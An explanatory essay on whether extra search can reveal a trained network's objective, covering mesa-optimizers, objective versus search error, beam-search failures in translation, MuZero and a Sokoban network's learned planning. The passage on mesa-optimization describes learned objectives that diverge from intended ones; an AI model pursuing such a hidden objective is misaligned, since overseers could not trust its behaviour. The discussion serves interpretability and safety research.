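# Why the search budget inside a trained neural network can rarely be varied on its own

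## Search error, objective error and the test of adding more search

In artificial intelligence, search means generating candidate answers, scoring them and keeping the best-scoring one. The objective is the rule that assigns the scores. Chess programs search over sequences of moves, route planners over roads, and speech recognizers over possible transcripts. There are nearly always more candidates than a computer could examine, so a practical search stops early. Its search budget is the number of candidates it may examine, or steps it may take, before it must answer.

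When such a system gives a bad answer, the cause may be a search error or an objective error. In a search error, the system's scoring would have ranked a better answer highest, but the search never reached it. In an objective error, the scoring ranks the bad answer highest, so the system would have chosen it however long it searched. Machine translation researchers call the second kind a "model error", which the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes as the model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation. Extra computing time can fix a search error but not an objective error, which it may make worse because a more thorough search is more likely to find bad answers that the scoring ranks highly.

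"Objective" here has a broader meaning than "goal" in ordinary speech. A chess program may value every piece correctly but mispredict the opponent's reply, and so give a losing move the top score. That is an objective error by the definition above, even though the program's goal in the ordinary sense is still to win.

A single comparison can show whether the search or the scoring caused a mistake. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and gives the example of a speech recognizer that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The engineer computes the system's score for both sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search missed it; if it scores the same or lower, the scoring is at fault. Repeating the comparison over many mistakes shows which part to improve. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring, even a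 perfect search would remove only about 5% of them. The test requires a better answer to compare with and access to the system's scores.

The budget test can be run without the readable score. The experimenter raises the search budget, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the bad choice goes away (search error) or stays (objective error). This requires a budget that can be changed on its own. Programmers often provide one, such as the number of positions a chess engine may examine, or the beam width in machine translation, which is the number of partial sentences the program keeps under consideration.

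### Search that nobody programmed

A neural network may also come to search without being programmed to. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer by this definition because it searches over the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix what the network computes, for settings that do well on the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion by which it selects among its possible outputs. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training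 happened to find that performed well in the training environment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two goals require different behavior. Suppose the agent walks up to a red object and stops. Its search may have failed to find a blue door, or its objective may score red objects highly. Adding more search seems like a way to tell which explanation is right.

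The definition depends on a system's mechanism, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. Learned search is a looser term than mesa-optimizer. It covers any process inside a trained network that builds, compares or revises candidate plans and that nobody programmed, whether or not the network contains an explicit objective function.

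Researchers disagree about whether training favours such processes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it does in varied environments. In their toy model, the training process can apply P bits of optimization, and the environment has N kinds of instance that each call for a different policy. Using f(x) bits to produce a model capable of x bits of search leaves (P − f(x))/N bits for tuning the policy directly for each instance. The model can apply all x bits of search to whichever instance it meets, so the x term dominates as N grows. They add that a search procedure is a compact replacement for a long list of memorized responses. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the compactness argument. It claims that training selects for the best function that fits within a fixed amount of computation rather than for a short program, and that search uses computation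 that a direct policy could use better. The essay allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, and Hubinger and colleagues also expect a penalty on running time to count against mesa-optimizers. Part of the disagreement is over what "search" means. The essay counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates. John Wentworth, replying in the comments, uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, and treats enumeration as the crudest such method. The argument about computation is strong against enumeration but much weaker against search in Wentworth's sense.

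### One budget, several explanations

Suppose a planner with a depth limit of 2 can look only two steps ahead. It finds plan P, worth 7, at depth 2, but would need to reach depth 5 to find plan Q, worth 10. The planner picks P. An observer who sees only this choice can explain it in two ways. The planner may score plans by a function U, with U(P) = 7 and U(Q) = 10, and have searched too little to find Q. Or it may score them by another function V, with V(P) = 7 and V(Q) = 4, and would pick P even with a higher depth limit.

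| Depth limit | Choice if it searches too little | Choice if it prefers P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | P |
| 4 | P | P |
| 6 | Q | P |

The explanations predict the same choice at depths 2 and 4 but different choices at depth 6. If a larger budget still does not reach Q, the planner chooses P under either explanation. A switch to Q shows that the planner had been missing something it scores higher, but a continued choice of P is evidence against the objective only if the larger search reached Q.

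Watching the planner on more problems at depth 2 would not help. Write C(x, B) for the set of candidates that a search reaches on problem x with budget B, and suppose that it picks the member of that set with the highest U. Now define a modified objective:

U′(x, c) = U(x, c) if c is in C(x, B), and minus infinity otherwise.

Limited search for U and unlimited search for U′ give the same choice on every problem, so they are two descriptions of a single policy (a rule that fixes the action in each situation). The budget test can separate them because U′ has the old budget built into it. If the real budget increases and U′ stays the same, the limited searcher moves on to better candidates, while the maximizer of U′ makes the same choices as before. But someone could keep the second description by writing a new U′ for each new budget, and then no result would ever refute it.

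Constructing an objective like U′ can be informative, even though U′ looks contrived. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) does this for programs that generate text. Greedy search picks the most probable next word at each step and often misses the most probable sentence. Meister and colleagues took the log-probability of the sentence and subtracted λ times a penalty. The penalty sums, over all the words, the squared gap between the chosen word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) and the lowest surprisal available at that point. As λ goes to infinity, greedy search exactly maximises this objective, and they proved a corresponding theorem for beam search. They also connected the modified objective with a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The same search can therefore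 be described as failing to maximise log-probability or as exactly maximising a different objective, which is arguably closer to what people want from text.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how far this freedom goes when we try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The paper splits behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and short-sightedness. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives. In the example above, the pairs that fit include a depth-2 search with U, an unlimited search with V,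 and an unlimited search for the worst plan with the negative of V.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that it does not help to assume the simplest pair is the likeliest, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying p to R yields π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One joins the planner that always returns π to a reward of zero everywhere. Another joins a greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, to a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. (Hubinger and colleagues mention much the same construction when they grant that a bottle cap "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.) Simplicity also does not favour a sensible pair over the pair with the signs of both planner and reward reversed. The argument assumes a programming language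 in which such operations take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. An observer must therefore bring assumptions about the planner or the reward that no amount of behaviour can supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

Varying the budget does not by itself get round the theorem, because one can treat the depth setting as another feature of the situation. The policy then covers all depths, and the theorem applies again. A budget test gets its force from knowing, independently of the behaviour, that the setting affects the planner but not the reward. With a chess engine, anyone can learn this by reading the code.

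Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. A customer who passes over a product may dislike it or may never have noticed it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, observe that without some restriction on attention, one can always claim that the customer ignored everything except the chosen product. Their only added assumption is that removing an unnoticed product does not change which products the customer notices. Under this assumption, if a customer picks x and removing y changes the pick, the customer must have noticed y and so prefers x to y. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, propose recording how people's provisional choices change as they keep thinking, which is close to testing the effect of adding more search in people.

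Some machine learning research has tried to infer an agent's goal and search budget together. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, modelled people as running a known iterative algorithm for an unknown length of time. They fitted the running time along with the goals, using navigation routes, human utterances and chess moves, and the budgets they inferred correlated with measures of the players' skill. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) treats agents as planners that alternate limited search with action, so it can recover a goal even from a plan that fails to reach it. Both methods rely on the researcher to supply a model of how the agent searches, and that model is missing for a trained network.

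### What the budget test assumes

A budget test supports its conclusion when the following hold:

- The scoring of options does not change with the budget.
- The procedure at the new budget is still the same procedure, only carried further.
- The tester reads the output in the same way at both budgets.
- More search brings the choice closer to the option that the scoring ranks best.

A conventional chess engine nearly meets all of these conditions by design. Its evaluation function is separate code that takes a position as input and does not depend on the time limit. With more time, the engine runs the same search loop for longer and reports the move it ranks highest.

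Training removes that separation. Let B₀ be the search budget during training and θ(B₀) the resulting weights. Training adjusts all the weights together so that a computation of size B₀ gives good answers. It does not set aside some weights for scoring plans and others for proposing them or reporting the chosen plan.

A network trained with a depth limit of 2 never reached Q, so training never directly shaped its score for Q. At depth 6, that score could come out as 10 or as 3. If it is 3, the network keeps P and the tester records an objective error. In a sense the record is right, because the network does rank P higher. But that ranking is an accident of running the weights at a depth never used in training, so it is weak evidence of what the network was selecting for at depth 2. The tester can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose that at depth 2 the network would have scored P at 7 and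 Q at 4, and that the extra steps lower P's score to 3. The network switches to Q, and the tester wrongly attributes the original choice to a search error.

A trained network may not even have a distinct scoring function to hold constant. In hand-written algorithms, we know what form the search target takes and how it enters the computation, but NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that nobody knows this for learned search. They suggest that a network might search over constraints on a solution, such as the threats a chess player must meet, without ever comparing complete plans.

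Keeping the search procedure constant is hardest in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. NicholasKees and janus note that if one layer contains a routine for evaluating positions, a later layer can use that routine only if training built it there a second time. Adding a layer therefore does not simply run the same procedure for one more step. Recurrent networks make this easier because they apply the same weights repeatedly. Researchers can let one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban run for additional steps before it moves, but the later steps may not continue what the earlier ones were doing.

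Where a network has no budget setting, experimenters instead vary the number of layers, the number of repeated passes through a block, the length of written reasoning or the number of sampled answers. We call such a quantity a budget proxy, and the values it took during training its trained range. Outside that range, the readout may also be unreliable. The readout is the last part of the network, which turns an internal state into an answer, and it was trained on states that arise after about B₀ steps. At depth 6, the internal state might encode Q, but in a form that the readout translates as P.

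The remaining requirement, that more search should approach the best option, can fail even when a programmer wrote the search, as it can in MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero runs ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time, but a trained network predicts what each move leads to and how good the result is. A classical theorem shows that, in this family of searches, the chance of picking a suboptimal action goes to zero as simulations accumulate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) works out what the theorem requires when the values come from a network. Each visit to action i returns μᵢ + δ, the true value plus an error, and the search averages over visits to get μᵢ + Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the mean error. If the errors cancel out in the long run, the guarantee still holds. If they don't, the search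 settles on the action with the highest μᵢ + Δᵢ. For example, if P has a true value of 7 and a lasting error of +4, and Q has a true value of 10 and no error, unlimited search picks P by 11 to 10, which counts as an objective error caused by a bad prediction.

Δ can also change with the budget. A deeper tree relies on longer chains of predictions, and Guei and colleagues, who trained their networks on chains of five steps, found that predictions become less accurate as the chains lengthen. In Atari games, states decoded from much longer chains drifted away from the true states, while in Go and Gomoku they stayed fairly accurate. Larger trees also contained more positions in which the search had kept placing stones after one side had won. These positions did little harm because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, but this could be known only by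 measuring it.

### Fixed weights and new weights

"More search" can refer to two different experiments on a learned system. One is to run θ(B₀) at a larger budget B. The other is to train again with budget B from the start, which yields θ(B).

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) varied the search budget of trained networks while keeping the weights fixed. A Go network trained at 800 simulations per move, about 0.1 seconds of search, kept improving when given up to 10 seconds, and kept level with AlphaZero, an earlier system that searches with the true rules of the game. In Atari, where training used 50 simulations, the average score over 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and finally fell a little. Even a single simulation, which amounts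 to choosing the action the network rates highest before any search, did well. Their explanation is that the network had by then learned to make many of the choices that search would have led to. If so, cutting the budget at test time does not remove all the effects of search, because training has already built some of them into the weights.

Guei and colleagues repeated the fixed-weights experiment with much smaller networks trained at 16 or 18 simulations. More search helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the system already played perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations, which Guei and colleagues tentatively attribute to accumulated prediction error. The improvement in Go, with the same method and nearly the same training budget, makes it hard to argue that deeper search in Breakout exposed a hidden objective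 at odds with scoring points, as the Breakout result alone might suggest. How far past B₀ a budget test remains informative depends on how accurate the learned parts remain there, which varies by game.

In their retraining experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks on Ms. Pacman, each with a different number of simulations per move, and then tested all of them at 50. Because the test budget was the same, the differences in play came from the weights. Networks that had more search in training improved faster, though as few as 6 simulations, fewer than the game's 8 possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares AlphaZero and MuZero training across several games, reports that raising the number of simulations during training leads to different playing styles, with mixed effects before any long-term gain. It also reports that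 in the Atari game Gravitar, training with fewer simulations produced the better player. The change in style shows that the training budget shapes what a network learns to do. It doesn't establish that the objective changes too, but there is no reason to assume that the scoring stays the same.

Running fixed weights at a new search depth tests the right network outside its trained range, while retraining at that depth stays within the trained range but tests a different network. Suppose that θ(2), trained at depth 2, picks P and still picks P when run at depth 6, while θ(6), trained at depth 6, picks Q. This doesn't show that θ(2) merely lacked search, because θ(6) encountered Q throughout its training and could learn a high score for it, an opportunity θ(2) never had. The results are equally compatible with θ(2) preferring P and with θ(2) having a scoring rule that would give Q a 10 but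 a search that breaks down before reaching it. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about θ(2) itself, such as whether it ranks plans it encountered in training the same way at depths 3 and 4.

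## Machine translation: a search budget set from outside the network

Neural machine translation is the clearest working example of a budget test, because one program scores the translations and another searches through them. The scorer is a trained network. Given a source sentence x and the beginning of a translation, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and to a marker that ends the sentence. The score of a complete translation y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, with the end marker counted as the last word:

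log P(y|x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

No program can score every possible translation of a sentence. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems have therefore relied on beam search, an approximate method that dates from the 1970s.

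### How beam search works

Beam search builds translations from left to right and keeps a list of the best n so far, where n is the beam width.

1. Start with a translation that has no words and a score of 0.
2. Extend every unfinished translation on the list by each word in the vocabulary, and add the log-probability of the new word to its score. Leave finished translations as they are.
3. Keep the n highest-scoring translations and discard the rest.
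4. If the top translation on the list is finished, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Beam search with n = 1 is greedy search. Suppose the network gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "A" a probability of 0.4, and that the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy search keeps only "The" and ends up with a sequence of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of width 2 keeps both first words and finds the sequence starting with "A", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

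The network never receives n as an input. Only step 3 uses n, so an engineer can vary the search budget without changing anything else.

### Exact search

Beam search can miss the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne measured how often it does, using a search that is slow but exact. Log-probabilities are negative, so every added word lowers a translation's score. Once the search has found a complete translation that scores −8, it can therefore discard any partial translation that scores −8.1, along with all its continuations.

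The program uses the score of the beam search result as its first bound. It follows one branch at a time as deep as it can, trying the end marker before any other word, and raises the bound whenever it finds a better complete translation. When no branches remain, the best translation it has found has the highest network score of all possible translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on 2,169 sentences from an English–German news test set, using a standard-size Transformer. They counted a search error whenever a search missed the highest-scoring translation, even if the translation it returned was good. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

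| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the network gave its highest score to an empty translation, containing only the end marker. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search errors in 53.6% of sentences. The empty translation also scored highest in other designs, for 47.7% of sentences in a recurrent network, 41.2% in a convolutional one and 25.8% in a larger, highly tuned Transformer.

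### Why wider beams gave worse translations

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) gives an example in which an empty translation scores −8.94. A 20-word translation whose words average −0.40 each scores slightly higher, at −8.0. If the average drops to −0.50, the 20-word translation scores −10, below the empty one. A common training technique called label smoothing lowers the average because it trains the network to reserve a little probability for every incorrect word.

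In the same example, a narrow beam avoids the empty translation. After the first step, the end marker's score of −8.94 is far below the scores of the ten most probable opening words, so a beam of width 10 drops it. A beam of several hundred may keep it. The other candidates then lose score with each word, and if they all fall below −8.94 before any is finished, the search returns the empty translation. Longer translations lose more score, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation scored highest for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

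*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) had already reported that wider beams found translations with better model scores, but that translation quality eventually declined. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. In an English–French test by Meister and colleagues, BLEU fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. Search errors at small widths had been hiding an objective error, because the model gave some poor translations higher scores than good ones.

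Meister and colleagues also changed the scoring while keeping the network and the search the same. When they added penalties for unevenly spread surprisal, BLEU at a beam width of 500 stayed at about 36. This is strong evidence that the score caused the collapse, rather than something peculiar to wide beams.

Simpler changes to the score helped less. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the new top-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the limit. Dividing the score by sentence length brought lengths back to normal, but exact search then reached a BLEU of 36.4 on about half of the test set, while ordinary beam search at width 10 reached 37.0 on the same half.

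Training choices also matter. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that a standard English–German Transformer scored the empty translation highest for 64.7% of sentences. This fell to 34.9% without label smoothing, and to 0.9% when machine-made translations of the training sentences were added. BLEU under beam search stayed between 26.8 and 28.1 throughout, so anyone watching only the usual output would have missed the change. Yan and colleagues still found much to improve in the ranking even when empty translations rarely came first, and standard Transformers ordered their ten highest-scoring translations about as well as chance.

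### Grammar correction, where more search did no harm

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained Transformers of the same design to translate and to correct grammatical errors. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while correction quality levelled off after width 10. At width 500, beam search still missed the translation the model scored highest for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, but in grammar correction it missed none at any width above 10. Exact search finished nearly all the corrections within 1,000 steps but only about half of the translations, and some translations took 100,000 or more.

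Stahlberg and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, which they measured by how much human answers to the same input differ. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few good corrections. The correction network assigned its top answer an average probability of 40%. In translation, even the 1,000 candidates of a very wide beam together rarely covered half of the probability. None of these networks used label smoothing, so smoothing cannot fully explain the loss of quality.

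Ambiguity can make a bad output the most probable one even when the network has learned its training data perfectly. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) makes this argument about contaminated data. Suppose 1% of the training examples for a sentence mistakenly pair it with a blank, and the other 99% divide evenly among 1,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.1%, so a network that reproduces these proportions exactly still ranks the blank highest, which is an objective error.

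Word inflection, such as producing the genitive plural of a German noun, is less ambiguous still. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, tested 90 languages and found that a Transformer never gave the empty string its highest score. Greedy search missed the highest-scoring answer less than 1% of the time. They could not determine whether ambiguity or a shortage of training data causes the problem in translation. A different kind of network, trained on only 56 examples of the language Zarma, did rank the empty string highest for 81% of test items.

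### Why the test works here

The conclusion is firm because translation meets the conditions for a budget test unusually well. Anyone who has the network can compute log P(y|x) for any sentence, including one the search never proposed. This also allows Ng's comparison of a wrong answer's score with a right one's. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* for a network that solves integrals. In 91.6% of its failures on one set of problems, the known correct answer scored below the wrong answer that beam search returned, so a perfect search would not have recovered it.

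A sentence also gets the same score at width 5 as at width 500. A wider beam only changes which candidates the search keeps. The network was trained without a beam, to predict the next word of existing translations, so there is no range of widths it was trained on. Stahlberg and Byrne note that corrections for length often work only at the width they were tuned for. Retuning them at every width would spoil the test, because it would change the objective along with the search budget.

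Exact search finds the translation the network ranks highest, which shows what beam search would find with a large enough budget. A tester who stopped at width 100 could not have known this, because beam search still missed the top translation for most sentences.

### Newer translation systems

The figures above describe older and much smaller systems than those in use today; the networks in the 2022 comparison had 121 million parameters. Some newer results look better. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to translate from German to English. Wider beams raised its BLEU score and barely changed its score on COMET, a learned measure of whether a translation keeps the meaning. The researchers suggest that the old problem with beam search may not apply to large language models.

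Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, found more mixed results when they translated English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation network of 3.3 billion parameters. Widening the beam from 1 to 7 consistently raised the average probability of the output, but only about half of the languages benefited from the widest setting. They did not test larger widths because earlier work had found them ineffective, so their results cannot show whether the old collapse would return. Few users would encounter it anyway, because production systems usually use widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

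Wider beams can also make a system produce the wrong language. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that this happened more often as the beam grew and BLEU fell as a result. When a French–German system wrongly produced French, it often nearly copied the source sentence. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found a similar effect in the language model Command R when users asked for an answer in a different language from the prompt. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the rate of answers in the requested language fell from 73.9% with greedy search to 65.6% with a beam width of 10.

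Yoshida and colleagues applied the more demanding check, exact search, to several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA. Some of the highest-scoring outputs were still degenerate. The newer work therefore shows that moderate beams need not make a large model's output worse, but it gives no reason to assume that the highest-scoring output is good.

### Better output with less search

A system that translates well at beam width 5 and badly at width 500 does not necessarily give the good translation the highest score. For the sentences where the empty translation came out on top, the network scored it above every good one, whatever the beam width. A narrow beam returned a proper sentence because it discarded the end marker at the first step, where the marker's score was low, regardless of the quality of the finished translation.

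Meister and colleagues' theorem lets us describe the network and the beam together as maximising a different score. But the beam's part of that score came from engineers, who could try several widths and keep the one that gave the best translations, so any preference for good output is largely theirs.

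## A Sokoban-playing network: giving it extra thinking steps

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a neural network to play the game without programming any search into it. They found that the network solved more levels when it had extra thinking steps before its first move, which makes it a natural candidate for testing how a learned search responds to a larger budget.

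They named the design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its core is a stack of recurrent layers whose memory has the same layout as the board. Every square has its own set of numbers, and each update combines them with the numbers of neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. DRC(3,3), the version that most later work examines, has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times per move. Let f be one run through the stack, iₜ the encoded image of the board at move t, and sₜ₋₁ the memory left from the previous move. The new memory is then

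sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

A small output network turns this memory into a probability for each of the four moves. The three runs share the same weights. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue across moves.

Guez and colleagues trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no copy of the game's rules and no program for predicting what a move would do. It played levels from a set of 900,000, and training made moves more likely when they led to more reward than expected. After a billion moves, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, compared with 56% to 84% for networks whose designs imitate particular planning algorithms.

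### What extra thinking steps change

In a thinking step, the network receives the same board again and the experimenter discards the move it outputs. Each thinking step runs the stack, f, three more times with the same weights. With six thinking steps at the start of a level, f runs 21 times on the opening position before the first real move, instead of 3.

Guez and colleagues added up to ten thinking steps and saw an improvement of about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, selected because a weaker network had failed each of them ten times. They likened the change to a longer search. A comparison network whose memory lacked the board layout did not improve, so extra running time does not help every recurrent network. The result also supported their claim that the network plans, because they defined planning by behaviour and their criteria included making good use of additional time, coping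 with unfamiliar levels and learning from little data.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion moves. Giving it six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

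Much of the gain came from avoiding greedy moves. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. When it failed, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one level, it moved a box to its target along a route that cut off another box. With thinking steps, it placed the boxes in a different order and solved the level. In a budget test, these failures would count as search errors.

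If the network worked like a conventional search program, levels that require more work from such a program should also require more thinking steps from the network. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial solution with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. They report no correlation between the number of positions A* expands and the number of thinking steps the network needs, though the caption to their plot mentions a weak one. Either way, one cannot treat a thinking step as a fixed amount of A*'s work.

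They also tried levels larger than the 10×10 boards used in training, after replacing the original output network, which accepted only one board size. For most collections of levels, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more steps didn't help further, though one level needed 128 steps. Another level showed overthinking, where further computation loses a correct answer. The network solved it with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. On a family of simple zig-zag levels, where boxes must travel through long alleys, the network solved every size up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

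Later work on the network's internals found a more ordinary cause for the zig-zag result than the objective error it seems to suggest. It would be strange if one more row of squares changed the network's objective.

### Plans that take shape over several steps

Researchers have used probes to see what happens during thinking steps. A probe is a simple model, trained separately, that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) and fitted probes that predict, for each square, whether a box will leave that square later in the game and in which direction. Together, these predictions map the routes along which the network will push the boxes.

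Bush and colleagues then gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra runs of the stack, and read off the map after each run. Over these runs, the maps matched the network's later moves increasingly closely. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced one that ran into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

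The higher success rate is better evidence than the improving match that the later plans are improvements. The match measures agreement with what the network goes on to do, so it would also improve if the network settled firmly on a bad plan.

The maps also guide the network's behaviour. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step toward the long one. When they edited the third layer, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. In the box levels, the player pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of cases. With random edits of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

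During training, the network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the time these maps became readable. In the longer training run by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network was learning when to take thinking time on its own on medium levels. If so, a smaller gain from added thinking steps doesn't necessarily mean the search is weaker.

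### Pacing

The network often walks in a small circle before it touches a box. It loses 0.1 points with every step and the circling leaves the puzzle unchanged, so training should have removed the habit unless the extra time made up for the lost points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the network uses it to gain computation.

Most circles begin within the first five moves of a level. When the network was given six thinking steps before it moved, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. In another experiment, the researchers waited until the network was about to walk a circle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path it would have taken after the circle, for at least 30 moves. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post by the research group FAR AI about this work, reports that 82% of N-step circles disappear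 when the network is given N thinking steps.

Probes gave further support. On hard levels, the plan's match with later moves scored about 51 out of 100 when the network began to circle, against 68 at comparable moments when it wasn't circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circling and 0.60 otherwise. The network thus tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does.

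Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with an idle action. They kept the penalty for a move at 0.1 points and set the penalty for idling between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the idling penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of walking, while the total number of steps spent in circles, counting idle ones, stayed roughly constant. Some circles still remained, and a few of them may be accidental.

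The network sets part of its own search budget. Even when a tester imposes no thinking steps, the network may take several on its own, and imposing six removes many of these. The tester knows how many steps were imposed, but the extra computation compared with an ordinary run is less than that number suggests and varies by level.

Pacing also makes it harder to say what counts as a search error. *Pacing Outside the Box* points out that greedy play may be reasonable under the step penalty, since solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward overall. Six steps of pacing reduce the reward by 0.6 points. A network that starts pushing early may be making a tradeoff that training rewarded, and imposed thinking steps override it. If the network then solves the level, it was capable of finding the solution, but searching for it might not have been worth the penalty on average.

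### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the computation in the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 paper. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. The researchers found that 59 of these hold the plan and named them path channels. Most stand for a single direction. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

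The plan develops as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the image of the board mark a few squares beside the boxes, the targets and the player. These are the beginnings of paths.
2. Other weights extend each path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend a path more strongly in a straight line than around a corner, so it usually turns only when something blocks it.
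3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same extension weights carry these back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where paths in different directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the others. The strongest survives.

Separate long-term channels hold pushes more than about ten moves ahead. They aren't part of this competition, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

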